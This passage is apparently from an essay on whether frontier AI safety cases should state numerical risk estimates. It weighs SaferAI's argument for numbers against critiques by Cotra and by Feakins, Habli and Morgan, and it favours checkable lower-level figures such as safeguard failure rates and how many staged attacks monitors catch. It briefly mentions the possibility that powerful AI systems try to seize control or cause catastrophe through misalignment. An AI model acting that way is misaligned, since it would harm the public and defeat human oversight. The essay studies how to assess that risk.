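Supporters of numerical estimates can cite the ninetyfold range, since two people can agree that a risk is "low" without noticing that they mean very different things. The SaferAI team argues that published estimates let experts find exactly where they disagree, even when the estimates are very uncertain. A developer can also include a number in the safety claim itself, such as a maximum probability that cyber misuse causes more than a given amount of damage. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that such a claim may be easier to support than the claim that a model poses no cyber risk.

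Critics worry that writing a guess as a figure such as 0.3% will make it look like a measurement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control, and that the risk is hard to bound confidently even over a few months. If a developer must report a probability below some limit, commercial pressure may lead it to keep adjusting its assumptions until the result complies.

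Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are concerned about safety cases that depend mainly on tests just before release. They want safety cases to cover a frontier model from its early development until its withdrawal. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because they don't crash during test flights. A demand for one number at release could draw effort away from safety work during the rest of a model's life, although the shuttle's fault tree shows that engineers can also use numbers to choose between designs.

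Critics are right that nobody can currently defend a small upper limit on the probability that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe through misalignment. A regulator that required such a limit would mostly get judgements. The case for numbers is much stronger for lower-level claims, where others can check them. A developer can report how often its safeguards fail on a random sample of real requests, how many staged attacks its monitors catch, and which test score would invalidate its argument that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous.

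Publishing a range for the top-level risk would still be useful if the developer labelled it as judgement and gave its reasons. Readers could then spot claims that conflict with the developer's own doubts, such as a claimed risk of one in a million when the developer has 1% doubt about its only safety argument.
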